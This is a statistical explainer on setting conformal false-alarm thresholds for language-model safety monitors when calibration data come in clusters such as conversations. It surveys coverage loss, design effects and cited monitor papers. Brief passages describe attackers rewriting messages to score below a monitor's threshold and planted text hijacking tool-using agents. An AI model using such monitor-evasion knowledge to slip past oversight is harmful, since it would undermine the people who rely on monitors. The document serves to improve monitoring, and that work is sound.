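# Clustered calibration data and conformal coverage: what is lost and how to set valid monitoring thresholds

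## Conformal thresholds, exchangeability and clustered calibration data

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to a fixed model's output without assuming a particular distribution for the data. In the simplest case, an analyst scores held-out examples, picks a threshold near the top of those scores, and obtains an upper bound on how often a new example's score will exceed it. The bound assumes that the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering.

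Data that arrive in groups, which statisticians call clusters, usually violate this condition. Messages from one conversation resemble each other, as do sentences from one document or answers to one prompt. If an analyst pools 1,000 messages from 50 conversations, the usual calculation treats them as 1,000 unrelated messages, and the resulting bound may be wrong.

The running example is a monitor for a language model, a classifier that gives each message a score, with higher scores for more suspicious messages. The operator sends every message scoring above a threshold to a human reviewer. Reviewers' time is limited, so the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of benign messages. This permitted rate is alpha. To set the threshold, the operator collects and scores benign messages. Each scored message is a row of the calibration set, and the messages of one conversation form a cluster.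 The number of clusters is b, the number of rows in each is m, and the total number of rows is n, so n = bm when all clusters have the same size.

### Split conformal calibration

The standard procedure takes its name from the split between the data that train the scoring model and the data that set the threshold. Spencer, Nicholls and Caprio (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, describe it for prediction sets, where the threshold decides which candidate answers stay in the set. For a monitor the same threshold serves as the alarm line:

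1. Fix the scoring model, then score n benign rows that played no part in training it.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute the rank k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If k exceeds n, use an infinite threshold, so that the monitor never raises an alarm.
5. Flag a new message if its score is above the threshold.

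Suppose the operator has nine benign scores, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.62, and permits a false-alarm rate of 20%. Then k = ceil(10 × 0.8) = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.44. Only one of the nine scores (11%) lies above it, which looks stricter than necessary. The difference comes from using n + 1 instead of n, which counts the new message in the ranking.

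Very small calibration sets give no usable threshold. At alpha = 5%, the operator needs at least 19 rows. With 18, the required rank is 19, which exceeds the number of rows, so the threshold is infinite.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let the calibration scores be S₁, …, Sₙ and the score of the new benign message be Sₙ₊₁, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal. If all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, every ordering is equally likely, so the new score's rank, counted from the lowest, is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to n + 1. The probability that the rank is at most k is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − alpha by the choice of k.

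This argument has a small gap, because the rank compares the new score with all n + 1 scores, but the operator has to compute the threshold before the new message arrives. Spencer and colleagues close the gap by replacing the new score with infinity. Let t be the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores, and let t′, the operator's threshold, be the k-th smallest after the replacement. Raising one score to infinity cannot lower the k-th smallest, so t is at most t′, and a new score at or below t is also at or below t′. If the new score is above t, the k smallest scores are all calibration scores. The replacement leaves them unchanged, so t′ equals t and the new score is also above t′. The new score is therefore at or below the operator's threshold exactly when it is at or below t.

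Without ties, a new benign message scores at or below the threshold with probability exactly k/(n + 1), which exceeds 1 − alpha by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise this probability.

The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the monitor. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy the same bound on false alarms while detecting almost nothing. But the proof requires the operator to fix the scoring model before calibration, because applying one fixed function to exchangeable messages yields exchangeable scores. An operator who tunes the model on the calibration rows loses this exchangeability.

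### Marginal and calibration-conditional coverage

Coverage is the probability that a new benign row falls at or below the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is one minus coverage. The probability in the proof is marginal coverage, which averages over both the new row and the calibration set. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) note in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw of the training and calibration data.

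An operator, however, fits one threshold and uses it for months. Calibration-conditional coverage is the share of future benign rows at or below that threshold, and it varies between calibration sets. If a calibration set happens to contain unusually few high-scoring benign messages, the threshold is too low and the monitor exceeds its false-alarm budget until somebody recalibrates it.

For independent scores from one continuous distribution, the threshold's coverage follows an exact Beta distribution across calibration sets. Let F(s) be the share of benign traffic that scores at or below s. Applying F to each of the n calibration scores gives independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of these uniform numbers, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*,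 credits the result to Vladimir Vovk's work of 2012 and to a later paper by Bian and Barber. The mean is k/(n + 1), which recovers the marginal guarantee, and the variance is k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With 1,000 independent benign messages and alpha = 5%, k is 951 and coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution. The average false-alarm rate is just under 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Roughly 95% of calibrations produce a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. A little under half produce a rate above 5%, so an operator who assumes the marginal guarantee holds for the fitted threshold will be wrong that often, even with independent data.

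The Beta law also requires independence, whereas the rank proof requires only exchangeability, a weaker condition. Gao (2026) warns in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that exchangeability alone does not support a high-probability bound on the false-alarm rate of a fitted threshold. Gao uses the Beta law to calibrate monitors that read the internal activations of language-model agents. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent benign units before any finite threshold qualifies, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee.

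### Where the proof fails under clustering

When calibration rows come from conversations, the simplest case has two calibration rows from conversation A and a new row from conversation B. The two calibration scores are correlated, and the new score is independent of both.

Swapping the second calibration row with the new row makes the first and third scores the correlated pair and leaves the second on its own. This changes the joint distribution, so the rows are not exchangeable, and there is no basis for claiming that all orderings are equally likely.

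The failure is easy to miss because each calibration row has the same distribution as the new row, and either is equally likely to have the higher score. The problem appears when several rows are ranked together, because a calibration row tends to score high or low along with other rows from its cluster, and the new row has no such rows in the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues explain the same point with pupils and classrooms. A researcher samples classrooms in a city, tests several children in each, and wants a prediction for a child from a new classroom. Relabelling the classrooms, or the children within a classroom, doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, but moving a child to another classroom does. Lee and colleagues call this weaker symmetry hierarchical exchangeability and build valid methods on it. It is the same as ordinary exchangeability when every classroom contributes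 one child.

In the smallest example of this coverage loss, one document supplies two calibration rows with identical scores, and the new row comes from a different document. The operator sets alpha to 1/3, so k = ceil(3 × 2/3) = 2 and the threshold is the second smallest calibration score, which is the value both rows share. If the three scores were exchangeable, the new row would have a 1/3 probability of scoring highest, and coverage would be 2/3. But there are only two independent draws, one for each document, so the new score exceeds the shared value with probability 1/2. Coverage is therefore 1/2, and the false-alarm rate is 1/2 instead of the planned 1/3.

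The tie between the two calibration scores does not cause the loss. If the scores differ by a hair, the chance of the new score landing between them is practically zero, and the ranks come out like this:

| Rank of the new score among the three | Exchangeable rows | Two nearly identical calibration rows |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 1/3 | almost 0 |
| Highest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Clustering makes the new score more likely to rank highest or lowest. This lowers coverage at the threshold above, but at a threshold equal to the lower of the two calibration scores (alpha = 2/3), it raises coverage from 1/3 to about 1/2. Correlated calibration rows therefore break the guarantee but don't always reduce coverage. The size of any loss depends on the number and size of the clusters, the strength of the correlation and the level of the threshold.

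Noonan points out that having independent clusters does not guarantee either the exact rank result for marginal coverage or the Beta distribution for calibration-conditional coverage when rows within a cluster are dependent. An operator who computes the spread of coverage from Beta(951, 50) when the 1,000 rows come from 50 conversations is using a formula whose assumption is false.

The guarantee also depends on where the new row comes from. Suppose a researcher pools the rows of a corpus, shuffles them individually, and splits them into a calibration half and a test half. A test row can then share a conversation with rows in the calibration half, just as a calibration row can. The shuffle makes the rows exchangeable, so the guarantee holds for that test half however strongly the rows cluster. It does not extend to messages from conversations outside the corpus, which are mostly what a deployed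 monitor will see. A later message from a conversation that already contributed calibration rows is a separate problem, which neither Noonan nor Lee and colleagues address.

### Where clusters arise in AI evaluation

Conversations are the most obvious case of clustered data. A monitor that scores every turn produces one row per turn, and all the rows from one conversation share a user, a topic, a writing style and often text. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to score the whole conversation so far at each turn. Late in a long conversation, successive scores are therefore based on nearly the same input.

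Prefixes of a reasoning trace or of an agent's action log are also dependent, since each prefix contains all the earlier ones. Choosing problems carefully does not remove this dependence. *PrefixGuard*, a 2026 failure-warning system for language-model agents, works on prefixes of this kind.

Data from documents can be clustered at several levels. Noonan uses the development set of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The set has 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs from 35 articles. Questions are clustered by paragraph and paragraphs by article, so treating the 1,204 paragraphs as independent would need justification. An analyst who wants independent clusters may have to use the articles, which would leave 35 clusters.

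Evaluators also create clusters deliberately, by sampling a model several times on the same prompt. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) suggests asking a system each question about ten times and ranking the answers by frequency. The method then computes one calibration score per question, the rank of the correct answer, so the repeated samples never enter the calibration set as separate rows. Calibrating on all ten answers would multiply the number of rows by ten without adding any questions.

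Clusters of prompts written from a template are harder to spot. A red team may generate hundreds of test prompts by changing the name, the product or the chemical in a handful of sentences, and the data file has no conversation or document identifier to mark the clusters. Gao counted independent templates when calibrating a monitor on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, and had only 23 independent benign units. Gao's formula requires 29 to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

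### Calibration units in recent monitors

Published monitors differ in what they count as one calibration example, and the choice decides whether clustering can hurt them.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses the single email as its unit. It calibrates phishing detectors on n = 2,000 legitimate emails and computes a conformal p-value for each new email: (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new email's score) / (n + 1). Flagging an email when this value is at most alpha gives the same decisions as the rank rule. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate on the test emails was 4.0% with a threshold tuned on validation data and 0.8% with the conformal threshold.

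Their proof assumes that legitimate calibration and test emails are exchangeable. The emails come from public archives such as the Enron collection, which probably contain repeated senders and long threads. Bista and colleagues removed emails with identical bodies, which eliminates exact duplicates like those in the two-row example. A reply that quotes the previous email, or the next week's issue of the same newsletter, would still pass this filter. The reported false-alarm rates are good evidence about other emails from the same archives, but weaker evidence about a new company's inbox.

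Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use a finer unit in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. They filter the arguments, or fields, of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of an email or the account in a payment. Their budget limits the hijacked fields that the filter misses, and each kind of field has its own threshold. The main results use every field that the agent emitted, between 145 and 531 per model for the kind that covers recipients and accounts. They acknowledge that fields of one kind from the same episode may be correlated, and that the field count may then overstate the effective sample size. They describe two remedies, keeping one random field per episode or scoring the episode as a whole, but use neither for the main results.

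Elsewhere the paper states that the fields are exchangeable when the episodes are independent and identically distributed. This is true if each episode supplies one field of the relevant kind, but it fails with two or more, by the exchange argument above. Each episode in the paper's data contains at most one attacked field per role, so the dependence affects only the count of harmless fields. This limits the problem for those benchmarks but would not protect a deployment in which one episode can produce several violations.

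Schirmer and colleagues treat the whole sequence as the unit, whether it is a conversation or a chain of reasoning steps. The monitor flags a sequence if any step crosses the threshold, so each safe calibration sequence contributes only its most suspicious step, and a conversation of 40 turns counts once. The rank proof then requires only that conversations are exchangeable with each other, so dependence among turns within a conversation does not affect it. The paper offers two ways to choose the threshold. One controls the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets, which is the marginal view. The other is stricter and controls the rate for all but a small fraction of calibration sets, which is the calibration-conditional view. Under either method, the false-alarm rate counts conversations rather than turns.

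The same approach is common in robotics. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which covers monitors for robot policies, applies the rank argument to the maximum score of each successful episode. Gao uses a larger unit than a single run. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack a tool-using agent, each unit is a task attempted ten times, and the calibration score is the highest score among the attempts that stayed safe. Even so, two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao treats this as a mismatch between calibration and test, which is a separate problem from clustering.

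### Drift and adversarial change

The problem with clustered data is how the calibration rows relate to each other; the new message still comes from the same traffic as the calibration messages. Drift changes the population itself. For example, benign scores move when users take up a new topic or a product launches in another country. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that failures from drift are silent because correct labels rarely arrive in real time.

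*Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors using 200 curated benign prompts, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. On Llama-2, the rate stayed close to 5% for held-out prompts from the same source. On real users' prompts, it exceeded the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, and removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little. Because the curated prompts scored lower than real ones, neither sampling whole conversations nor using more curated prompts would have helped.

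Both the traffic and the scorer can drift. Spencer and colleagues show that when a quantum processor's noise changes over time, the scores stop being exchangeable even if the underlying data remain exchangeable. Updating a monitor's model after calibration can break exchangeability in a similar way.

A standard inequality, which both Bista and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues cite, bounds the error rate under drift. If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is ε, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε between them, the error rate is at most alpha + ε. The inequality assumes that the calibration was valid before the shift, so it does not account for clustering. In the two-row example, the calibration and deployment distributions are identical, so ε is zero, but the false-alarm rate is still 1/2 against a target of 1/3.

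An adversary can make the new row depend on the monitor itself. An attacker who rewrites a harmful message until it scores low does not change the distribution of benign messages, so the false-alarm guarantee can still hold while the monitor misses the attack. Guarantees against errors that an attacker controls are much harder to obtain. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a short proof for systems that release some outputs and get feedback only afterwards on whether those outputs were bad. The adversary waits for the first release and makes that output bad. The error rate among released outputs is then 100%, and only a procedure that never releases anything is safe from this attack.

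## How much coverage clustering costs

Even when benign traffic never changes, a threshold calibrated on clustered rows may fall short of its target coverage on average over calibration sets. Its coverage also varies more from one calibration set to the next than it would with the same number of independent rows. As the number of clusters b grows, the average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/b, but the spread shrinks only in proportion to 1/√b, so the spread is usually the larger problem.

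The results below assume that the clusters are independent, that each has m rows, and that a new row comes from a conversation or document with no rows in the calibration set. The target coverage is p = 1 − alpha.

### Identical rows within a cluster

The effect of clustering on coverage has an exact formula when all m rows of a cluster have the same score. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) derives it by counting. Sorted from lowest to highest, the n = bm scores form b blocks of m equal values. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, which lies in block ceil(k/m), so it is the ceil(k/m)-th smallest of b independent cluster scores. By the argument for independent rows, coverage has a Beta(ceil(k/m), b + 1 − ceil(k/m)) distribution, with mean ceil(k/m)/(b + 1).

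Suppose an operator wants 90% coverage and calibrates on five documents of 20 identical rows each. With 100 rows, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k = ceil(101 × 0.9) = 91. Ranks 81 to 100 all belong to the highest-scoring document, so the threshold is the highest of the five document scores. Average coverage is therefore 5/6, or 83.3%, and the average false-alarm rate is 16.7% instead of 10%. In about a third of calibrations (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), the false-alarm rate exceeds 20%.

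Having more clusters does not remove the problem if the permitted false-alarm rate is low. With 50 conversations of 20 identical messages and a permitted rate of 1%, k is 991, so the threshold is the highest of the 50 conversation scores. The average false-alarm rate is then 1/51, or 1.96%, almost double the permitted rate.

If the operator had kept one row from each cluster, the procedure would have returned an infinite threshold in both examples, because it would have needed the 6th smallest of 5 scores in one and the 51st smallest of 50 in the other. Copying each row 20 times makes the threshold finite but adds no information about the upper tail.

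Identical rows can also raise average coverage. With five documents, the average can only be a multiple of 1/6, whatever the target:

| Target coverage | Rank k among 100 rows | Rank among 5 documents | Average coverage | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 80 | 4 | 66.7% | −12.3 points |
| 80% | 81 | 5 | 83.3% | +3.3 points |
| 90% | 91 | 5 | 83.3% | −6.7 points |
| 95% | 96 | 5 | 83.3% | −11.7 points |
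| 99% | 100 | 5 | 83.3% | −15.7 points |

Raising the target from 79% to 80% increases average coverage by almost 17 percentage points, because the threshold moves from the fourth document to the fifth.

Few calibration sets consist entirely of exact copies, and Ramos and colleagues present the model as an idealisation. Scores from a monitor that rescores the whole conversation at every turn may come close to it.

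### A limit on the average loss

When rows are partly correlated, average coverage depends on the details of the dependence, but the number of clusters limits how far it can fall. Lee and colleagues prove such a limit for Pooling CDFs, a method that averages the clusters' score distributions and takes the threshold from that average. With b clusters, its average coverage is at least 1 − alpha − (1 − alpha)/(b + 1).

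When all clusters have the same size, Pooling CDFs sets the threshold at the pooled score of rank ceil(n(1 − alpha)). Ordinary split conformal calibration uses rank ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), which is never lower. A higher threshold cannot reduce coverage, so the average coverage loss from pooling clustered rows is also at most (1 − alpha)/(b + 1).

For equal clusters, a short proof extends the rank argument for exchangeable rows:

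1. Imagine that the new row arrives with the other m − 1 rows of its cluster, which the operator never sees. There are now b + 1 clusters and n + m rows.
2. Let t be the k-th smallest of all n + m scores. Reordering the clusters, or the rows within a cluster, does not change t. Under hierarchical exchangeability, every row therefore has the same probability of scoring at or below t. At least k of the n + m rows do so, which makes this probability at least k/(n + m).
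3. The operator's threshold is the k-th smallest of only n of these scores, so it is at least as high as t. The new row falls at or below it with probability at least k/(n + m).

Since k is at least n(1 − alpha), the last expression is at least (1 − alpha) × b/(b + 1), which is the limit from Lee and colleagues. The proof holds however strongly the rows of a cluster depend on each other.

In terms of false alarms, the average rate is at most alpha + (1 − alpha)/(b + 1):

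| Calibration clusters | Highest average false-alarm rate, 5% target | Highest average false-alarm rate, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.8% | 17.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.1% |

The cluster size m does not appear in the limit, so a calibration set of 50 conversations has the same worst case whether each supplies two messages or 2,000. The loss in percentage points is nearly the same for both targets. But a loss of 1.9 points raises a 5% rate to 6.9% and almost triples a 1% rate, so having few clusters is a bigger problem for operators with strict targets.

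The floor k/(n + m) cannot be improved in general, because identical rows have average coverage of exactly k/(n + m) whenever m divides k. In the two-row example, k and m were both 2 and coverage was 2/4. A similar argument, counting from the highest score down, gives an upper limit of (k + m − 1)/(n + m) if scores from different clusters never tie. Identical rows reach this limit when k is one more than a multiple of m. With 50 conversations of four identical messages, a target of 89.5% gives k = 180 and average coverage of 88.2%, which is the floor. A target of 90% gives k = 181 and average coverage of 90.2%, which is the upper limit.

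Moderate dependence may barely reduce average coverage. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with an 80% coverage target and a correlation of 0.5 between the noise terms of two rows from the same group. Across 500 trials, Pooling CDFs covered 76.6% of new rows with ten calibration groups of two rows, and 79.5% with fifty groups of five.

Independent rows would have produced almost the same shortfalls, because pooling CDFs omits the n + 1 correction. With independent rows, coverage is 16/21, or 76.2%, at rank 16 of 20, and 200/251, or 79.7%, at rank 200 of 250. Both simulated values lie within one standard error of these figures, so the simulation provides no evidence that clustering lowered average coverage.

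### Average loss under partial dependence

Noonan calculates the average coverage loss for normally distributed scores using the indicator correlation ρ(p), which also determines how much coverage varies between calibrations. This is the correlation between the marks of two rows in the same cluster, where a row's mark is 1 if its score is at or below the true cutoff and 0 otherwise. The true cutoff is the score that a share p of benign traffic does not exceed. The correlation between the scores themselves can be quite different.

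Let N(t) be the number of calibration rows with scores at or below the t-quantile of benign traffic scores. The threshold's coverage is above t exactly when N(t) ≤ k − 1, so average coverage equals the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that N(t) ≤ k − 1. For a specified model, we can calculate the distribution of the count in one cluster, combine b such distributions, and integrate numerically, which avoids simulation noise.

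The table below gives results for clusters of four rows, a 90% target and a score correlation of 0.79, which corresponds to an indicator correlation of about 0.5. Both columns show the change from k/(n + 1), the average coverage for independent rows.

| Clusters | Change in average coverage | Largest loss the general limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.68 points | −2.60 points |
| 50 | −0.34 points | −1.32 points |
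| 100 | −0.17 points | −0.67 points |
| 200 | −0.09 points | −0.34 points |
| 400 | −0.04 points | −0.17 points |

The coverage loss halves each time the number of clusters doubles, and it stays at about a quarter of the worst-case loss. With 50 clusters, average coverage is 89.7% against a target of 90%, a difference few operators would notice.

A normal approximation suggests a formula for this change, or mean drift:

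drift ≈ (m − 1)/(2n) × [p(1 − p)ρ′(p) − (2p − 1)ρ(p)],

where ρ′(p) is the rate at which the indicator correlation changes with the level p. Above the median, the drift is negative whenever the indicator correlation is positive and does not rise with p. In the Gaussian model with 50 clusters, the formula agrees with the numerical result to within 1%.

Noonan also shows that the formula can fail. Suppose each conversation has four messages, whose scores are two independent random numbers, each used twice, in random order. Two messages share a number with probability 1/3 and are otherwise independent, so the indicator correlation is 1/3 at every level. With 50 conversations and a 90% target, the formula predicts a drop of 0.2 points, but average coverage rises by 0.05 points. The scores come in pairs, so the threshold can only move in steps of two rows. The resulting rounding effect is as large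 as the drift the formula describes.

The indicator correlation does not determine average coverage. With a single calibration conversation of four messages and alpha = 20%, k is 4 and the threshold is the highest of the four scores. Two kinds of clustering both give an indicator correlation of 1/3 at every level, but their average coverage differs. If the scores are two independent random numbers, each used twice, average coverage is 2/3, or about 67%. If all four scores are identical with probability 1/3 and independent otherwise, it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 4/5 = 70%.

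Noonan's paper is an unreviewed preprint by one author, who used AI models for the derivations, code and writing. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the paper's main theorems and the counterexample, but not the numerical drift values or whether real conversations satisfy the assumptions.

### Spread between calibrations

Clustering has a larger and more predictable effect on the spread of coverage between calibration sets. Noonan's main theorem states that, for a fixed cluster size m and a growing number of clusters, the variance of calibration-conditional coverage approaches

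p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ(p)].

The term p(1 − p)/n is the approximate variance for n independent rows. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to correct for sampling in groups. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rows that would produce the same approximate variance. The effective sample size falls from n when the indicator correlation is 0 to b when the correlation is 1. A negative correlation would make clustered rows more informative than independent ones.

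The theorem assumes independent clusters with the same joint distribution, exchangeable rows within each cluster, a continuous score distribution, and a new row that is independent of the calibration set. The proof works with counts of rows:

1. As in the derivation of the Beta law, replace each score by the share of benign traffic at or below it. The threshold's coverage is again the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which may now be correlated within clusters.
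2. Coverage is at or below t exactly when at least k of the uniform numbers are at or below t. A statement about coverage thus becomes a statement about the count N(t).
3. N(t) is the sum of b independent cluster counts. The variance of one cluster's count consists of m individual variances, each t(1 − t), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ(t)t(1 − t). The total is mt(1 − t)[1 + (m − 1)ρ(t)].
4. By the central limit theorem, the sum over many clusters is approximately normal, with b times this variance.
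5. Close to the target level, a surplus of x rows below the cutoff lowers the threshold's coverage by about x/n. The standard deviation of coverage is therefore the standard deviation of N(p) divided by n.

Steps 3 and 5 explain why the indicator correlation matters here. A threshold is an order statistic, so its error depends on how many calibration rows fall on each side of the true cutoff and, to this order of approximation, not on how far from it they fall.

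Survey methods for estimating quantiles have used the same idea for decades, and Noonan traces it to a 1952 paper by Woodruff. The formula also has a familiar form. Noonan adds a direct proof for the coverage of a fitted threshold, without requiring the score distribution to have a density.

Noonan tested the formula at a 90% coverage target on simulated calibration sets of 50 clusters with four rows each. For each setting, the simulation drew 20,000 sets with normally distributed scores and calculated each threshold's coverage exactly, without a test sample.

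| Correlation between scores | Indicator correlation | Effective sample size | Simulated standard deviation | Standard deviation from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 161 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 129 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 102 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 79 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

The standard deviation nearly doubles between independent rows and identical rows, from 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points. The formula closely matches the simulation across this range, and it remains accurate when the dependence has a different shape. In three models with an indicator correlation of 0.5, one of them Gaussian, the simulated standard deviations were between 3.3 and 3.4 percentage points, and the formula gives 3.35.

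With a score correlation of 0.8, coverage has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about ten times the drop in average coverage under nearly the same dependence. An operator who looked only at the average would therefore miss most of the harm from clustering.

Coverage has an exact Beta distribution at both ends of the table. With 200 independent rows, the distribution is Beta(181, 20), and coverage falls below 85% in 1.5% of calibrations. With 50 clusters of four identical rows, it is Beta(46, 5), and coverage falls below 85% in 11.2% of calibrations. An operator who planned for a 10% false-alarm rate is therefore more than seven times as likely to get a rate above 15% with the clustered rows as with the independent ones.

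When the rows are identical, calibrations that miss the 90% target tend to miss it by more. Average coverage does not show this, because it is slightly higher for the identical rows (90.2% against 90.0%). The probability of missing the target is also slightly lower, at 43% instead of 47%.

Small samples have the same problem without any clustering. Ramos and colleagues calculate that with 30 independent rows and a 90% target, coverage falls below 85% in about 15% of calibrations. A clustered set of 200 rows that behaves like 50 independent rows carries a similar risk, but its row count makes it look much safer.

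For the running example of 1,000 benign messages from 50 conversations of 20, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives these approximate values:

| Indicator correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 1.2 points |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 2.2 points |
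| 1 | 20 | 50 | 3.1 points |

Large clusters magnify the effect of weak dependence. An indicator correlation of only 0.1 cuts the effective sample size by about two-thirds, because each message shares its conversation with 19 others. If all messages in a conversation scored the same, the exact distribution of coverage would be Beta(48, 3). The average false-alarm rate would be 5.9%, and 11% of calibrations would produce a rate above 10%, which practically never happens with 1,000 independent messages.

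The formula is an approximation for many clusters at a fixed target, and the theorem gives no minimum number of clusters. The formula becomes unreliable when few clusters have scores near the cutoff. In the earlier example with 50 conversations of identical messages and a 1% target, it gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but the exact value from Beta(50, 1) is 1.9 points. That distribution is also heavily skewed, so adding and subtracting two standard deviations would give a poor interval. The calculated spread is only a rough guide when a target leaves just a handful of conversations above the threshold.

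Clusters of unequal size need a different average of m in the design effect, one that gives more weight to large clusters.

### Bounds for other kinds of dependence

Some bounds on the coverage loss do not assume clusters. They apply to more situations, such as drift and time series, but are much weaker than the cluster-based bound when independent clusters exist.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) bounds the coverage loss for any joint distribution of the data. For each calibration row, the bound uses the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all n + 1 scores before and after that row is swapped with the new row. For ordinary split conformal prediction, the average coverage loss is at most the sum of these n distances divided by n + 1. If the rows are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

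This works well for independent rows whose distribution changes slowly. Barber and colleagues also give a weighted version that multiplies a row's weight by a factor r, below 1, for each step back in time, so recent rows count more. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation per step, the coverage loss is at most 2ε/(1 − r). With ε = 0.0001 and r = 0.99, the bound is two percentage points.

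The bound is vacuous when the rows in a cluster are identical. Before a swap, a calibration row always equals the other rows in its cluster. After the swap, a row from another cluster takes its place, and with continuous scores the probability of a match is zero. The two joint distributions are therefore mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. Every total variation distance is then 1, so the bound allows a loss of n/(n + 1), or nearly 100 percentage points. With 50 clusters, the actual average loss is at most two points.

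Weaker dependence makes the distances smaller, but adding clusters does not. Suppose every conversation has two messages, whose scores are identical with probability 0.1 and independent otherwise. Swapping one message with the new row changes the joint distribution by exactly 0.1 in total variation, however many conversations there are. With 1,000 conversations and a 95% target, the bound on the coverage loss is therefore still almost 10 points, while the cluster-based limit is less than 0.1 points. Reweighting the rows does not help, since every calibration row has the same distance. Barber and colleagues say that the guarantee is meaningless when the bound is very large, and they recommend the method when one has reason to expect only mild violations of exchangeability.

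Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, take a different approach based on concentration and decoupling. Concentration means that the share of calibration rows below a cutoff is probably close to the true share. Decoupling means that the new row behaves almost as if it were independent of the earlier data. In the paper's first version, from 2022, Oliveira and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least

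1 − alpha − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_test.

The calibration share is within ε_cal of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ_cal, for any cutoff chosen from the training data. The term ε_test measures the new row's remaining dependence and is zero for a row from an unseen, independent cluster.

This bound shrinks as clusters are added. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent terms strays from its mean, can supply the concentration terms when applied to cluster counts. For b equal clusters, it gives δ_cal = 2exp(−2b × ε_cal²). With 50 clusters, the best choice of ε_cal still leaves a possible coverage loss of about 23 points. With 5,000 clusters, the possible loss is 2.8 points, and the cluster-based limit is below 0.02.

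The gap arises because the concentration argument bounds the average of the calibration distribution by controlling its spread. The spread shrinks roughly as 1/√b, so the resulting bound improves slowly as b grows. But the method of Oliveira and colleagues can handle data with no independent clusters, such as a single long log in which events far apart in time are almost unrelated. The cluster-based limit would be useless for such a log because the whole log would count as one cluster.

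Ramos and colleagues measure how far the distribution of coverage is from the Beta distribution for independent rows. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which coverage values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The average coverage of the two distributions cannot differ by more than this distance.

In the example of 50 clusters with four identical rows each, a normal approximation puts the distance between Beta(46, 5) and Beta(181, 20) at about 1.6 percentage points. Most of that distance reflects the wider spread of Beta(46, 5), and the averages differ by only 0.15 points. The distance is therefore a loose bound on the average loss of coverage. It also gives a bound on the probability of an unusually bad calibration, but Ramos and colleagues warn that this bound can be conservative too.

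The same analysis also covers time series whose statistical properties stay constant. For such a series, the approximate variance of the threshold's coverage is p(1 − p) plus twice the sum of the indicator covariances at every time lag, all divided by n. The sum plays the same role as the design effect, but dependence fades as observations get further apart in time instead of stopping at the edge of a cluster.

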